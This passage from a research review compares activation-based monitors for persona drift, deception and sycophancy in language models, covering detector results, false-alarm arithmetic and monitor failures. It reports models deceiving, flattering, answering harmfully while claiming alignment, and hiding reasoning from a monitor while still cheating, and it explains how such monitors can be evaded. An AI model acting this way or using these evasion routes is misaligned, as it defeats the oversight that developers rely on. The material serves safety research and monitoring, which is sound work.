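| Models | Qwen3-235B | Smaller models, such as Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B |
| Personas | 1,000 | 48 to 200 |
| Activations | Last token of the prompt | Average over answers in character |
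| Controls | Secure code | One aligned model, one incoherent model |
| Fine-tuned models | One per kind of code | Three to five per family |
| Participation ratio | Lower, most clearly in the last layers | Higher, including in controls |

The results only partly conflict. Costa and Vicente claim that insecure code lowers the ratio more than secure code does. That claim is compatible with an increase in every model, misaligned or not, because the ratio might have risen less in the misaligned models than in the controls. The results do conflict over the general effect of fine-tuning, since even secure code lowered the ratio in Qwen3-235B's final layer.

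The shared shift can't explain either result. The participation ratio depends on differences from the mean, so moving all the roles by the same amount doesn't change it. The number of roles probably isn't the main cause either, because using fewer roles lowers the estimated ratio both before and after fine-tuning.

The choice of activations is a more promising explanation. The last token of a prompt has the same activation every time, whereas an average over answers depends on what the model happens to write. If fine-tuning makes a model less steady in character, as the questionnaire results suggest, role vectors averaged over its answers will contain more random variation, spread over many directions. The earlier example, with variances of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, has a participation ratio of 2.5. Adding random variance of 0.05 in each of a hundred directions raises the ratio to about 5.5, although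 the characters have gained no new structure. Lower stability could therefore raise the ratio for averaged answers without changing it at the last token of the prompt.

The fall in Qwen3-235B may have a simple cause too. The fine-tuned model may begin its answers in fewer ways. In the final layer, the activation at the last prompt token mainly determines the first word of the answer, so less varied openings would lower the ratio there, even if earlier layers represented the personas as richly as before.

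Both fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-235B also became much less coherent. On open-ended questions, coherence fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 in the model trained on insecure code and to 45.6 in the control, which was trained on secure code. Incoherence doesn't always lower the ratio, however, because the ratio rose in the August experiments' control, which was also incoherent.

Researchers could settle the matter by measuring the ratio both ways at every layer in one set of fine-tuned models, with several training runs for each dataset and a control that stays coherent. If random variation explains the rise, the rise should shrink as they collect more answers per role. It should also shrink if the original and fine-tuned models read the same fixed answers instead of writing their own. The researchers would also need to report which directions gained or lost variance, because the ratio could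 fall if either the Assistant Axis or another direction came to dominate.

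## How detectors built on one or several directions perform

A developer can compare detectors by checking which measurements separate harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, without knowing how many dimensions personas vary along. Nobody seems to have compared a detector based on the Assistant Axis with the alternatives. The closest experiments use directions that researchers built for a particular kind of harm. In one, a panel of seven directions missed about a tenth as many harmful models as a single direction did. Other results suggest that the choice of directions matters more than their number.

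### Detecting deception and flattery

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, adapted the role-vector method to two harmful behaviors, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For deception, they wrote prompts for eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Each character answered ten questions about leaving out awkward information, such as when handing a troubled project to a colleague. For sycophancy, they used five flattering characters, five who push back, and twelve questions. Both sets also included the default assistant.

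The main model was Llama 3.2 3B. With two versions of each character's instructions, every deception persona gave only 20 answers, compared with 1,200 per role in the map by Lu and colleagues. The researchers then averaged the activations at layer 14 as in that map, subtracted the mean of all the personas, and built three detectors from the resulting vectors:

- The contrast direction is the average of the harmful personas minus the average of the harmless ones. An example's score is its dot product with this direction.
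- The second detector scores examples by their projection onto PC1 of the persona vectors.
- The third is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. It sees only each example's projections onto the first three components.

The first principal component (PC1) cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones for both behaviours, and the default assistant lay near the harmless group. This is a weak test because about half the characters on each list were harmful, so PC1 was likely to capture that difference. Performance on examples from other sources is more informative.

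The researchers used five existing datasets for each behaviour. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The contrast direction and PC1 transferred most consistently to the new data, while later components were less reliable. The researchers describe this transfer as "non-trivial" and show the individual scores only in charts.

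The three-component probe did better than a probe on the raw activations for most pairs of training and test datasets, but sometimes did worse when both came from the same dataset. A plausible reason is that the probe on raw activations has much more room to learn quirks of one dataset. It takes 3,072 inputs from Llama 3.2 3B's residual stream rather than three, and the training sets had between 84 and 599 examples.

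The study doesn't settle whether three components are better than one. The researchers attribute the gains on deception to the three-component probe in the text, but to PC1 in the chart's caption. Six of the ten test sets also had 40 examples or fewer. With 40 examples, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a small gain on one pair of datasets could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the work on Llama 3 8B, but they contradict themselves on whether the larger model's axes came from its own answers or the smaller model's.

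The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes trained on one cluster did well within it but poorly on the other, so sycophancy may involve at least two patterns of activation. Projecting onto the persona components improved transfer between the clusters. A joint set of components, built from 13 harmful and 12 harmless personas, also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy, which suggests that the two harms have something in common.

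None of these detectors used the Assistant Axis. The axis contrasts the Assistant with characters like ghosts and bards, so it might poorly separate a spin doctor from an archivist, who both sound like office professionals.

### What one axis would miss or confuse

The evidence for such failures varies. In the table, "measured" means researchers observed the problem on the Assistant Axis, "inferred" means it follows from related measurements, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but untested.

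| Case | Likely error | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and malicious characters equally far from the Assistant | Treats them alike | Measured |
| Deceit or flattery in an assistant's manner | Misses it | Conjectured |
| A fine-tuned model whose reference axis has moved | Misses harm or raises false alarms | Inferred |
| Harmless poetry, fiction or role-play | Raises a false alarm | Lower scores measured, alarms inferred |
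| Ordinary answers in another language | Raises a false alarm | Measured |

The first case is the pair of *angel* and *demon*, which no threshold on the axis will separate.

The second case would be the most serious, because nothing would prompt a developer to look. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that often gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned. A preliminary analysis found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were perpendicular in every model, though unrelated directions are usually perpendicular too.

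Some evidence also suggests that the axis would register deceit. In Qwen, *transparent* points toward the Assistant and *subversive* away from it, so a secretive character might score somewhat lower. Flattery seems more likely to go undetected. The traits that Lu and colleagues found most similar to Llama's default Assistant include *supportive*, *generous* and *diplomatic*, and a flatterer could easily seem to have all three. Projecting Mahadik and Skapars's spin doctors and flatterers onto the axis would be an easy test.

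The third case arises because fine-tuning can rotate the Assistant Axis. It can rotate other reference directions too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared the direction that separates true from false statements before and after training. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.97 after fine-tuning on a persona, but only about 0.58 after training that caused emergent misalignment. A detector that kept the old direction would therefore be least reliable on misaligned models, which most need monitoring.

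Recomputing the axis after fine-tuning doesn't fully solve this. The new axis always has the new default persona at its positive end, so a default persona that has become harmful will still look normal. Scores on the old axis can reflect the change, but movement along that axis may not cause the harmful behaviour. *Social Priors* (2026) gave Qwen 3 32B four sets of expectations about how people trust and cooperate. All four versions moved away from the original model along the Assistant Axis, and the antisocial one moved farthest. Capping the axis did not change how strongly they endorsed the social world they had learned about.

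Harmless fiction is probably the most common source of false alarms in English. Requests for a particular literary voice lower the score, possibly because writing a story and playing a character use some of the same mechanisms. Danilov and colleagues built their own axis from the Assistant to role-played characters and found that strengthening features associated with storytelling moved the model toward the role-play end.

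Nobody seems to have counted how many stories would trigger a detector built on the Assistant Axis, but a related detector, the general deception probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), flagged many innocuous pieces of fiction. Probes aimed at a more specific kind of lie did better. It can also be difficult to decide what counts as a false alarm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model told to play a liar may, like an actor, have no intention of deceiving anyone.

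Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default Assistant tends to fall farther below the English threshold in languages with less text on the web, so they suggest setting a separate threshold for each language.

A detector can also seem to detect harm when it is only detecting a role prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They first compared the characters' false answers with true answers from the default assistant. Most of the earlier lie detectors they tested did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the same role prompt, so the prompt could no longer be used to tell them apart. One detector fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below chance, and another from 0.86 to 0.44.

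They also built a new detector, whose training examples included instructions to answer incorrectly. It scored 0.98 in both tests. Like the detectors that failed, it used a single direction, so the improvement came from better training examples rather than extra dimensions. The Assistant Axis may have a similar weakness to the failed detectors, because the role-playing answers used to build it all followed an instruction to play somebody.

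### Panels, probes and distances

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) more directly compared one direction with several in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They monitored four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters during fine-tuning, using trait vectors for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and measured how far the average had moved along each vector.

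A regression model then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. The researchers fitted the regression on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from three other datasets. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned.

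| What the monitor measured | Type of regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Main direction of movement among the traits | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One "evil" trait vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance moved, in any direction | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

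Detection using all seven traits worked much better than detection using the main direction alone, even though that direction explained 78.6% of the variance in movement. The main direction barely distinguished two versions of Llama that had moved almost equally far along it but differed along the remaining directions. One gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

The panel's advantage depended on which traits it measured and how it combined them. Seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. A random forest can learn that a fall in honesty is dangerous only when harmlessness also falls. With a linear regression, which adds up the traits with fixed weights, the panel had little advantage over a single direction. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone led to the same decisions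 as all seven traits, though the most useful traits varied between models.

These figures are for fine-tuned models and are averaged over many prompts, so they don't show how a panel would perform in a single conversation. The main direction ran from harmlessness and helpfulness to power-seeking, rather than along the Assistant Axis.

A panel also needs calibration. Without it, the random-forest version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it still missed 16.4% after recalibration. It was unreliable for models that were already misaligned when monitoring began. It also gave little warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, four triggered the alarm before the misbehaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards.

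Trait vectors that work well in one setting may be uninformative in another. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) took eight trait vectors that had perfectly separated held-out examples and applied them to two kinds of training text that taught a model the same false facts. The aim was to see which traits distinguished the kind of text that can induce misalignment. Only sycophancy did so for all seven facts, and the researchers suspect that this result reflected the compliant wording of their instructions.

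Measuring distance from the Assistant's usual region would catch the polite saboteur from the earlier example, without the need to name harmful traits in advance. However, distance doesn't show what kind of change occurred. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or safe answers. Training on the safe answers moved Llama 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones. An unusual but harmless conversation topic might also move a model away from its usual region.

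A probe on several persona components needs labelled examples of harm, unlike a detector that only measures distance. With those examples, the probe can learn which departures are harmful, at least for the kinds of harm in its training data.

### The price of more alarms

Suppose a developer monitors ten directions separately, and each alarm goes off in 1% of harmless conversations. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

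1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ = 0.096

or about 9.6%. To bring the total down to about 1%, each alarm must go off in only 0.1% of harmless conversations, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996.

In a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, the looser setting would produce about 96,000 false alarms and the stricter one about 10,000. Even if the stricter setting caught all 100 harmful conversations, about 99% of the conversations it flagged would be harmless.

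When the directions are correlated, fewer harmless conversations are flagged, because a conversation that sets off one alarm tends to set off several. The figures in the table hold if the ten scores follow bell curves in harmless conversations, each alarm still has a 1% false-alarm rate, and every pair of scores has the same correlation.

| Correlation between scores | Chance of at least one false alarm |
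|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.8 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% |

If the correlation is 1, all ten alarms go off in the same conversations, so nine of them detect nothing extra. The combined false-alarm rate is highest when no two alarms go off in the same conversation, because the rates then add up, to 10% for ten alarms. The relevant correlation is between scores in harmless conversations, and the angle between two directions doesn't determine it. Ideally, the alarms would agree on harmless conversations and respond to different kinds of harm.

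Setting a stricter threshold for each alarm means missing more harm, sometimes much more. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they were limited to 1%. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds a developer could use in practice.

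Those rates are per turn, so a false alarm is more likely in a longer conversation. If errors were independent across turns and alarms, an alarm with a 1% error rate per turn would go off in 14% of harmless 15-turn conversations, and at least one of ten such alarms would go off in 78%. The real figures would be lower, because scores in neighbouring turns tend to be similar.

A panel can combine the scores from its directions into one prediction instead of raising a separate alarm for each direction. Nghiem and colleagues combined seven scores this way and applied one threshold, so their 2.0% false-alarm rate is for the whole panel. This approach requires enough labelled examples to learn how to combine the scores.

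### The case for one axis

Each reading from a one-axis monitor takes one dot product, about 5,000 multiplications in Qwen 3 32B, which is negligible beside the billions the model performs for every token. Building the axis requires no examples of harm, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate what will go wrong.

The underlying contrast also appears in all three models that Lu and colleagues mapped. In their role-prompt test, harmful responses very rarely followed answers near the Assistant end. If this holds in ordinary use, a normal score is good evidence that a conversation is safe, though a low score is only weak evidence of danger.

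The axis could therefore serve as a first screen. Mahadik and Skapars note that developers often use a low-compute probe to decide when to run a classifier that needs more compute, which reduces false alarms. If the axis flagged 10% of conversations, a slower detector would run only on those, and it could distinguish the angels from the demons. But it would never run on a deceiver with a normal score. If the axis flagged 80% of harmful conversations and the second detector caught 90% of those, the system would catch 72%. The role-prompt test included too few consultant-like villains to show what share of harmful conversations the axis would flag.

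### When only the text is available

People who use commercial models over the internet usually cannot read the models' activations, so they have to look for drift in the text. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that does this for coding agents. Drift here means forgetting the user's instructions, repeating mistakes the user has already pointed out, or inventing earlier agreements, which is a different problem from taking on a persona such as a ghost or a demon.

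The tool compares each user prompt with short example sentences, some describing good working habits and others known mistakes. It turns the texts into embeddings and calculates

drift score = average similarity to the three closest good examples − average similarity to the three closest bad examples

The tool adds a warning to the model's instructions when the score falls below −0.032. If the averages were 0.50 and 0.55, for instance, the score would be −0.05, which would trigger the warning. The averages can give some examples more weight than others.

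Wang raised the AUROC on 100 invented prompts from 0.51 to 0.79 by rewriting abstract maxims as concrete sentences about tasks. It later reached 0.92, but that figure is probably too high because he had added examples adapted from test prompts that the tool had misjudged. In the abstract, Wang reports 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but in the body of the paper he writes that those results are still to come.

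The tool analyzes the user's messages, not the model's replies. This can still be useful because the user's latest message predicts much of the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis. But the tool can't detect when a model responds badly to an innocent prompt. The coding-session benchmark by Ding and colleagues examines the replies themselves, partly with simple checks of whether the model followed a required format.

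Reading the replies can also miss falsehoods. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript. In one test, the researchers chose questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to make it change its answer. They kept only responses that didn't mention the hint's source, so a reader would see an ordinary wrong answer. In such cases, activations may contain evidence that the text lacks.

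### Bad behaviour that moves elsewhere

A detector can also become less reliable because developers act on its readings. Africa and Irving, as mentioned earlier, worry that training a model toward the right point on every known dimension might only push the bad behaviour into dimensions that nobody measures.

The geometry allows this. Suppose a developer adds a penalty to training for movement along each measured direction d₁, d₂ and so on:

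total loss = task loss + λ[(h · d₁)² + (h · d₂)² + …]

Here h is the change in activation since training began, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for any change perpendicular to every measured direction. With seven directions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, at least 4,089 dimensions remain unpenalised. If the task rewards bad behaviour, training might produce it through changes in those dimensions.

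Whether training would find a way to evade a detector is an empirical question. Africa and Irving cite a study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers trained the models against the monitor, the models learned to hide their reasoning and continued to cheat. Africa and Irving also cite a case in which training a model to ignore a cue that invites flattery made its written reasoning a less faithful account of how it reached its answers.

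Those examples concern text, and there is less evidence about persona directions. Drake and Eberstadt removed the insecure-code direction throughout training, and some misalignment remained. The model may have learned the behaviour another way, or the behaviour may never have depended entirely on that direction.

Africa and Irving also see a reason for hope, because if behaviours are linked as they suppose, correcting one may correct others and leave fewer ways for the bad behaviour to reappear. They advise researchers to keep the signals they use to monitor a model out of its training. A developer could follow this advice by using a panel only to decide which models need closer testing, as Nghiem and colleagues propose for theirs.

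Keeping the scores out of the training objective may not be enough, because a developer who trains twenty models and releases the one with the best score still selects for whatever produces good scores, including bad behaviour that the panel doesn't detect. Keeping some directions out of both training and selection would be a partial check, since they might still reveal a change that the others no longer do.
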